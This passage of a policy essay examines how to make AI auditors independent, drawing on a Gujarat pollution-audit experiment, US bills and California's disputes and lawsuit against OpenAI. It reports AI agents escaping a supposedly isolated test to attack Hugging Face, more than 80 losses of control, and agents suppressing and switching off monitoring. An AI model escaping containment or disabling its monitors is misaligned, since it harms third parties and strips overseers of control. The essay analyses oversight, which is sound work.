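Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable than very low ones. The new rules cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

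About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose from 57% by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

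Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit, and in more than 70% of cases when a plant was over ten times the limit. More honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear a severe penalty.

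The experiment can't show which of the reforms mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Random assignment without a proper fee might have left auditors unable to afford the measurements, while a higher fee without re-checks might only have increased their profits.

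More government inspections were a less attractive alternative. They were a costly way to cut pollution, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, because the state had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. The state's leadership approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effects could weaken over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began colluding with the auditors.

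### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same basic conflict of interest. An auditor that expects a developer to hire it again has a reason to describe a serious violation as a minor deviation. But there are far fewer AI developers than polluting factories, and few organisations could audit those developers. By comparison, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second.

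Suppose three qualified auditors serve five developers, and a public office assigns them at random each year. An auditor would have an 87% chance of working for any particular developer at least once in the next five years. It couldn't count on working for the same developer next year, but it would still have reason to stay on good terms with all five developers. Its staff might also want jobs at the developers, which pay very well.

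Duflo and colleagues think a small market helps to keep auditors honest, because each has a valuable reputation to protect, but that recent US history shows this isn't enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An AI auditor with five clients could depend on each for a fifth of its income.

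Annual reassignment would also be wasteful, because an auditor might spend months learning how a developer stores its logs and assigns permissions and then have to move on. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. A three-year term seems a reasonable compromise. The developer couldn't dismiss the auditor during that term, but a public office could remove an auditor that did poor work.

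Re-checks would work well for some questions. A second team could recount the computing hours for a sample of jobs, or repeat a test on a saved copy of the model. It is harder to re-check whether a safeguard is "adequate", because two competent auditors could disagree. On such questions, a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward auditors for guessing its opinion, so bonuses should be limited to questions with a definite answer.

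A random re-check is also better at catching repeated lying than a single lie. Suppose an auditor makes 50 findings and falsifies 10 of them. If another team re-checks 10 of the 50 at random, it has a 92% chance of picking at least one false finding. If the auditor falsified only one, the chance is 20%. Gujarat's auditors falsified a large share of their readings, but an AI developer might need its auditor to hide only one dangerous test result. The second team should therefore re-check all the findings that would matter most if wrong, and a random sample of the rest.

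### How much an audit can establish

Even an honest auditor can report only what it could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this limit clear to readers of an audit. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and many co-authors elsewhere, some of whom work at organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would have more work if governments required audits.

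At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

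Nobody can currently clear a developer of a charge that it deceived its auditors. Proving a violation can be much easier, because one authentic log entry may show that engineers used a model too early, whereas proving that they never did requires confidence that the logs are complete. A public authority that receives a level 1 audit that found no violations should not call the company compliant without adding how little the auditor could check.

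An audit can also go out of date quickly. If an auditor approves a safeguard in March and the company changes the model in April, the March result may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

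They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would enforce such standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, though the government would have the final say on its standards. It would be modeled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee accountants who audit public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it declined. Supervision alone left the companies free to choose their auditors, and it would leave AI developers free to do the same.

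### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

Most current designs leave the choice of verifier to the developer.

| Design | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315, annual audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer in full; state and public with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer in full, and probably the Commerce Department; public with redactions |
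| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Developer, from organisations that Commerce licenses | Developer | Developer, or Commerce by revoking the licence | Developer and Commerce in full; public with redactions |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company | Company, and anyone it decides to tell |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Company, while the scheme is voluntary | Depends on the agreement | Company, while the scheme is voluntary | Depends on the agreement |
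| Hassabis's industry body, if it copied its financial model | The body | Members, through fees | The body | The body and its supervising agency; public sees penalties |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

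The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has sensible rules on independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But a developer that disliked an audit could still pay in full and hire a different auditor the next year. This gives auditors a reason to please the developer, an incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed.

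The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, so it both establishes facts and gives an opinion on whether the company broke a rule. That's acceptable if the attorney general treats the opinion as advice. Redactions are a bigger problem, because the developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the report, and officials who ask for access still get the redacted version. A company under suspicion could black out the passage that mattered. It would have to give the type of redaction and the reason for it, but officials would need some other legal power to read the redacted text.

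The FRONTIER Act copies much of this for its annual audit. One clause gives officials access only to a redacted report, but another requires the company to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted. Congress should resolve the contradiction by keeping the second clause.

Under the bill, an "independent verification organization" licensed by Commerce would continually assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas the annual audit covers only whether the company follows its own framework. The organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold a finished report. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would then have a week to judge whether the response was good enough.

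Licensing gives these organisations a reason to be strict. Commerce would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This might encourage organisations to recommend every safeguard they can think of. But a company would still prefer a licensed organisation that complained less, and the bill's rules on verification don't stop it from switching to one.

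The reporting rules are also uneven. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For other violations of the verification rules, such as a refusal to hand over records, it "may" tell the federal and state attorneys general, but it might not if it hoped to keep the company as a client. Making that referral compulsory would protect the organisation from blame, since the company would know that the organisation had to report.

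People harmed by a model could sue the organisation that had assessed it only if they could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, an organisation might face claims of billions of dollars over a model it didn't build, and few would want the work. But because lawsuits would rarely hold these organisations to account, much would depend on how carefully they were licensed. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the licensed organisations were independent of the industry.

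California has considered ways to improve the supply of verifiers. *Trust but Verify* lists a stronger evaluation ecosystem among the state's remaining needs. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers would have chosen whether to seek a certificate and from which body, giving these bodies the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help an office that assigned auditors, but it would do little about the conflict of interest if developers continued to hire them.

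The external auditors promised in the White House accord are an even weaker check. Because the accord is voluntary, a signer could replace an auditor it disliked or keep the findings from the government. Auditors might still gain useful experience under the accord before the Illinois requirement begins.

### Evaluators inside companies, or an industry body

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that the teams could check whether the companies followed their safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other companies.

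An embedded evaluator could notice things that an annual auditor would miss. In the example of the model that engineers used too early, the evaluator might see their messages about it the same afternoon. But someone who works alongside the engineers every day may come to see the company's problems as they do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors find it very hard to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would help, as would letting them report to an outside office without the company's permission. A company could still end a voluntary arrangement when it became uncomfortable, which is when the evaluator would be most useful.

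Rubio-Licht also cites a Politico report that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act as a way to embed outside evaluators in companies. The July text gives the licensed organisation access to staff, systems and records on request, so the organisation would have to know what to ask for. It doesn't quite require companies to embed evaluators.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July that the US should lead a standards body, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test advanced models before release. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to CNN. FINRA is a private non-profit, supervised by the SEC, that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. Brokers pay for it through fees, but they can't choose their examiner or refuse an examination if they want to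 keep doing business with the public.

A similar AI body could pay much more than a government agency, and members would have less reason to fear that a hostile president would read everything they submitted. It could also assign examiners itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can afford to lose one. An AI body with six members paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if one left. The members would also be judging their direct competitors, and the largest could press for tests that suit their own models.

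Government supervision would reduce this problem if the government could approve the body's fees, appoint a majority of its board and overturn its decisions. Membership would also have to be compulsory, which requires a statute. Without these conditions, the body would be closer to a trade association than to FINRA.

An honest verifier also needs someone to act on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessors alone can't change companies' behaviour, and that companies should have a duty to fix what the assessors find. The results from Gujarat support her view, since the plants with little to fear from the regulator hardly changed.

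### Investigating a particular accusation

Routine audits are badly suited to the employee's accusation, because the next one might be eleven months away. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical incident. Commerce should assign it to an organisation other than the company's usual verifier, as the text appears to allow. The usual verifier already knows the company's systems, but if it had recently approved the company's controls on internal use, it would be investigating its own mistake, with its licence at risk.

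The state official in the example should start by ordering the company to preserve the access logs and test records, since the company controls both. A public office would then choose an investigator that hadn't worked for the company in recent years, and pay it from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The investigator would need the right to copy the original logs and interview the engineers without their managers present. After the Hugging Face intrusion, outside researchers had to work with the access OpenAI gave them, which would be an unreliable arrangement for an investigation that a company might not want.

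The company should see a draft and have perhaps two weeks to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the investigator should decide the final wording. The investigator would then send the report to the company and the attorney general on the same day. The attorney general would decide whether an incident involving twelve engineers on one afternoon amounted to a violation, and would have to persuade a court to impose a fine.

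If the accusation concerned a nuclear weapon or a foreign intelligence service, a government team with clearances would have to take over at least part of the investigation. A private investigator could still check unclassified records, such as those that show when the company ran a test and who received the result. This would make it harder for officials to invent a violation or hide one at a company they favoured.

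## OpenAI and California's frontier AI law as a test case

California had no independent investigator of this kind in 2026. That year a watchdog group repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety frameworks, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and the state's attorney general sued. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so these disputes are an early test of whether anyone can make a company do so. OpenAI says it complies with SB 53, and news outlets had reported no court ruling on any of the claims by late November.

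| Dispute | Who noticed | Who established the facts | Who decided whether it broke a rule | Who named OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, February | The Midas Project, a watchdog | Only OpenAI, from its own tests | Nobody publicly | The Midas Project |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | A court may | OpenAI |
| Missing risk levels, September | The Midas Project | The Midas Project, from public documents | Nobody publicly | The Midas Project |
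| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI | Only OpenAI so far | A court may | The attorney general |

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and the safeguards each level requires. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first OpenAI model to be treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, but chose the rating as a precaution because the model had passed all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs.

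Within days, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

The disputed sentence of the framework concerns what a High rating in cybersecurity triggers. OpenAI must tighten its security and stop outsiders from misusing the model. It also needs safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model internally on a large scale. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. The two sides read the condition for these misalignment safeguards differently:

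- The Midas Project: a High rating in cybersecurity is enough.
- OpenAI: the model must have a High rating in cybersecurity and also "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over extended periods.

OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the April 2025 version, offers some independent support for OpenAI on this narrow point. It gives the sentence the same meaning as the Midas Project did, but adds "probably".

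The timing is harder to defend. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition before the release. Instead, it explained and relied on the condition in the same document.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its own experts had found that the model did not, but that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of long independent tasks. OpenAI seems to have treated doubt about autonomy differently from doubt about cyber capability. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It couldn't definitively measure autonomy, but it accepted the finding that the model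 lacked it, which on its reading meant that it didn't need the extra safeguards.

Outsiders also couldn't tell how many OpenAI employees were using the model, or for what, although the safeguards depend on large-scale internal use. The attorney general's office could have asked, but it told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The public therefore had an accusation and a denial, but couldn't know whether anyone with legal powers was investigating.

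### Who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days during a test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI identified the agents as its own some days later and announced this on July 21. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

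Hugging Face, the victim, therefore noticed first, but only OpenAI had the records to explain what its agents had done. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave, published reports the same day. OpenAI says it commissioned and published a separate independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

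METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand records, so they depended on the access that OpenAI gave them. Investigators with only voluntary access can check whether the logs fit the company's account, and may find things that the company would rather not publish. But they can't be sure they have seen every relevant record, or make an executive answer questions under oath. The agents' logs also don't show who at OpenAI had seen earlier warnings, a question that later became an important part of California's case.

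The logs may have gaps. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor who samples a company's logs would first have to check that its agents hadn't interfered with them.

The intrusion also reopened the argument about OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin and two other experts argued that the July models appeared to have reached that level in cybersecurity. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

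One way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the July attack, but he acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute because it might require more serious flaws than the agents had used. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish the results.

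Johnston also returned to his February complaint. OpenAI had said that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and the July agents had worked on their own for days. This is a good argument that OpenAI needed those safeguards by July, even on its own reading, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy in February.

### The missing risk levels

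In May, between these two disputes, OpenAI had published another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for four areas:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each new model is supposed to get a level from one to three in each area, and the level determines the safeguards. In September, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had published none of these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. If that is right, twelve levels are missing. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), an article in the Romanian business magazine Capital drawing on Fortune's reporting, gives both sides.

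OpenAI again said that it complied with the law. It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. According to OpenAI, the May document explains how those practices fit regulatory requirements.

This answer works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, so readers at least got a rating for that risk, although on a different scale. Loss of control was the risk people most wanted to see rated after the Hugging Face intrusion, but according to the Midas Project, the framework has no separate assessment for it.

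OpenAI did publish relevant evidence. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. The documentation also describes real-time monitoring for misalignment. But readers can't tell from a comparison with an earlier model whether Astra belongs at level one, two or three. Without the level, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company applied the safeguards it had promised.

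SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, in its report on a new model, the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. The omission is probably a violation if the framework SB 53 enforces is the May document, but OpenAI has a better defence if it is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's website describes the May document as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", which favours the Midas Project's view.

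This accusation was much easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can read the published documents and see whether a rating is there. But a missing rating doesn't prove that OpenAI never made one, since its staff may have assigned all twelve levels and left them out of the published reports. Skipping the assessment would be much more serious than not publishing the results, and only OpenAI's internal records could show which happened.

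### California's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

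The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address it.

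The complaint's cover page cites two laws, but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. SB 53 could still matter under this law, because California courts can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

The claim about misleading statements also depends less on the ambiguous wording of OpenAI's frameworks, which the state would have to interpret to show that the company broke them. To show deception, the state has to establish that the company's assurances were likely to mislead the public. A court could find that OpenAI's promises of strict control and constant oversight were misleading without deciding what "long-range autonomy" means.

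The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was hazardous. This may be why the complaint emphasizes so heavily what OpenAI knew. But lead paint was in a great many homes, and the state would have to persuade a court that a series of intrusions into particular computer systems threatens the public similarly.

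The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up the resulting profits. It also wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far larger if it counted each misleading statement separately. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million after a California court counted its misleading statements about pelvic mesh individually. A court order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because it could change how the company tests its models.

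### What the attorney general could learn

The most important new fact in the complaint came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A watchdog could not have worked out this number from system cards.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have ended inside OpenAI's own systems. To judge how serious they were, the state would need to know what each agent did, how long it was out of control, whether it reached anyone else's systems and how OpenAI found out.

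The state says OpenAI refused to provide this detail. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information. A judge may have to decide whether the company's answers were adequate, but the dispute already shows that a subpoena doesn't guarantee quick access to the facts.

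The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. It can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to order the company to hand over documents, with limits on who may read the sensitive ones. Useful records would include:

- staff messages about escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack
- the original log of each loss of control, with the time at which someone noticed it
- any risk levels that OpenAI assigned under its May framework, with dates
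- the internal discussion of whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards

The risk levels and the discussion of GPT-5.3-Codex relate to the Midas Project's claims, so a court might let the state obtain them only if it finds them relevant to this case. If the court does not, the attorney general could investigate those claims separately under SB 53.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out deserves some weight, because a rival that had searched its logs less thoroughly might not have been sued. The state could address this by sending the same questions to every large developer. The state also has a financial reason to be lenient with the industry. Half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the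 money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Frameworks that an outsider can check

OpenAI's frameworks are about as vague as other developers'. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it examined a score below 25% for defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticized OpenAI more strongly, arguing in their paper's title that its 2025 Preparedness Framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

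The February dispute would have been much simpler if the framework had contained a rule like this: "Before more than 50 employees use a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safety group must record which misalignment safeguards are active, whatever the model's autonomy." An investigator could check that rule with a list of users and a dated record. If OpenAI had thought the rule too strict, it would have had to change the rule openly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also recommends paying attention to change logs that give reasons, because without them outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

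SB 53 gives companies little reason to write such rules. A company chooses its own commitments and risks a fine if it breaks them, so its lawyers will prefer commitments that are hard to break. California could reduce this problem by requiring each framework to specify who makes a decision, what evidence they need and what record they keep. It could also require every company to identify the one document that SB 53 enforces. The state could then make sure that someone can tell when a company has crossed its own safety thresholds. It wouldn't have to choose those thresholds itself, which would be difficult while the tests are changing so quickly.

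## Whether to publish the names of firms that break the rules

Once an investigator establishes that a company broke a rule, the authority must decide whether to publish the company's name. Publication requires few resources, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue may fear bad publicity more than a $1 million fine. But a mistaken announcement harms an innocent company, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to report less.

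### What an authority can publish

Authorities and private groups publish company names for several purposes, and not all of them involve an accusation.

| Publication | What it shows | How readers can misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of covered firms | The law applies to these companies | They may take a listing as official approval |
| Safety ranking | Graders think some companies' practices are better than others' | They may think a low-ranked company has broken the law |
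| Notice of an open investigation | Officials suspect a violation | They may treat the suspicion as proof |
| Confirmed violation | An authority has found that a company broke a specific rule | They may assume that every other company obeyed it |

The argument for publishing confirmed violations has four premises:

1. AI developers care about their reputation among customers, staff and investors.
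2. The finding is accurate, and the rule is clear enough to show what broke it.
3. Publicity changes the conduct of the named company or of similar companies.
4. The benefit is greater than the loss of candour and security.

The first premise probably holds for staff and investors. Wiblin argues that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because the companies fear that employees will decide their employer is one of "the bad guys" and leave. Investors would also want to know about a confirmed violation before buying shares in Anthropic's planned offering.

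Customers are less likely to react, because the people harmed by a frontier model are often not its users. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal, the service ChatGPT subscribers received did not get worse. A business that runs the same agents on its own systems has more reason to worry. But news that a model got past another organisation's defences also advertises the model's capabilities.

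### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on the third premise comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace-safety law. In May 2009, its headquarters told most regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

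In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for publicity to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a dangerous employer. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger penalty. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to try to stay just below it.

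In the 2017 draft of the study, Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the penalised one. If the original penalty was just above the cutoff, inspectors found about 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than if it was just below. OSHA didn't always follow its own rule, so passing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations. The comparison workplaces averaged 2.36 violations, so this was a 73% fall.

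The improvement lasted for at least three years, and serious accidents also became rarer. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, even when they were close to the publicised one. Nearby workplaces in the same sector also reduced violations that the press release hadn't mentioned, which suggests that managers wanted to avoid publicity themselves and weren't just learning which rules OSHA was checking.

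The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft gave a deliberately conservative figure of at least 40. Because the two figures differ so much, the number is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

There is also less evidence about the company that OSHA named than about its neighbours. The publicised workplaces seemed to improve, but the sample was small and Johnson calls the result suggestive. Naming a company may therefore help mainly by warning others.

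Pressure from workers seems to have led companies to improve. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that companies improved only where unions were strong. Workers could use a press release to argue for safer conditions, with a union giving them the power to insist on those conditions.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more attentive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning.

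The share of restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. After a restaurant displayed its grade, revenue rose by 5.7% with an A and 0.7% with a B, but fell by 1% with a C. Customers could act on the information easily because another restaurant was usually nearby. But the rise in grades may overstate the improvement in kitchens, because an inspector may be tempted to overlook a minor fault when one more lost point would drop a restaurant below an A.

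Later research casts doubt on the hospital result. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the reported 20% fall in hospitalisations using more data. They point out that California's largest salmonella outbreak hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so cases would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent effect in other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

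In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall was clear only when compared with central and northern California. It was statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of southern California. The study is still useful evidence that published grades affect sales, but not that they prevent illness.

### Whether these effects carry over to AI companies

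OSHA's press releases publicized violations that would not otherwise have been news, such as missing guardrails at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the news every day, so one more critical story might change little. An official finding would still add something that press coverage can't, such as an answer to the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Johnson attributes the large effect of OSHA's press releases partly to rare inspections and small penalties, which meant that publicity added a lot to the deterrent. California's maximum fine is also small for a large AI developer. Geography matters less for AI, because researchers in San Francisco and London read the same news. If the pattern across sectors holds, naming one developer would affect other developers but not, for example, banks that use AI.

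Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they have bargaining power because they are scarce and can easily find another job. They may use it less than the workers in Johnson's study did, because missing AI safeguards, unlike missing physical guardrails, mostly endanger strangers rather than the workers themselves. Speaking up can also be risky. Wiblin describes how OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, which the Wall Street Journal linked to a leak investigation. OpenAI said there had been a breach of trust but would not say exactly what it was.

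Long-established brands already have a reason to behave well. In the magazine Choices, Jin and Leslie report from their own research that restaurant hygiene was worse in places with many tourists, who don't come back. AI developers depend on monthly subscribers, so they are more like neighbourhood restaurants, and naming them for violations would add less to the pressure they already face.

A fall in violations of anything like 73% seems unlikely. A smaller effect on other developers is plausible but will be hard to confirm, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, while Johnson had data from about 150,000 inspections.

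### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

AI companies already face one regular exercise in public comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes grades for the leading developers about twice a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) openly aims to create "reputational pressure". The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six categories:

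- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of far more capable systems
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside experts read a file of evidence on each company and graded the company in each category. Much of the evidence was public, and companies could add to it through a survey. The experts included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

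| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
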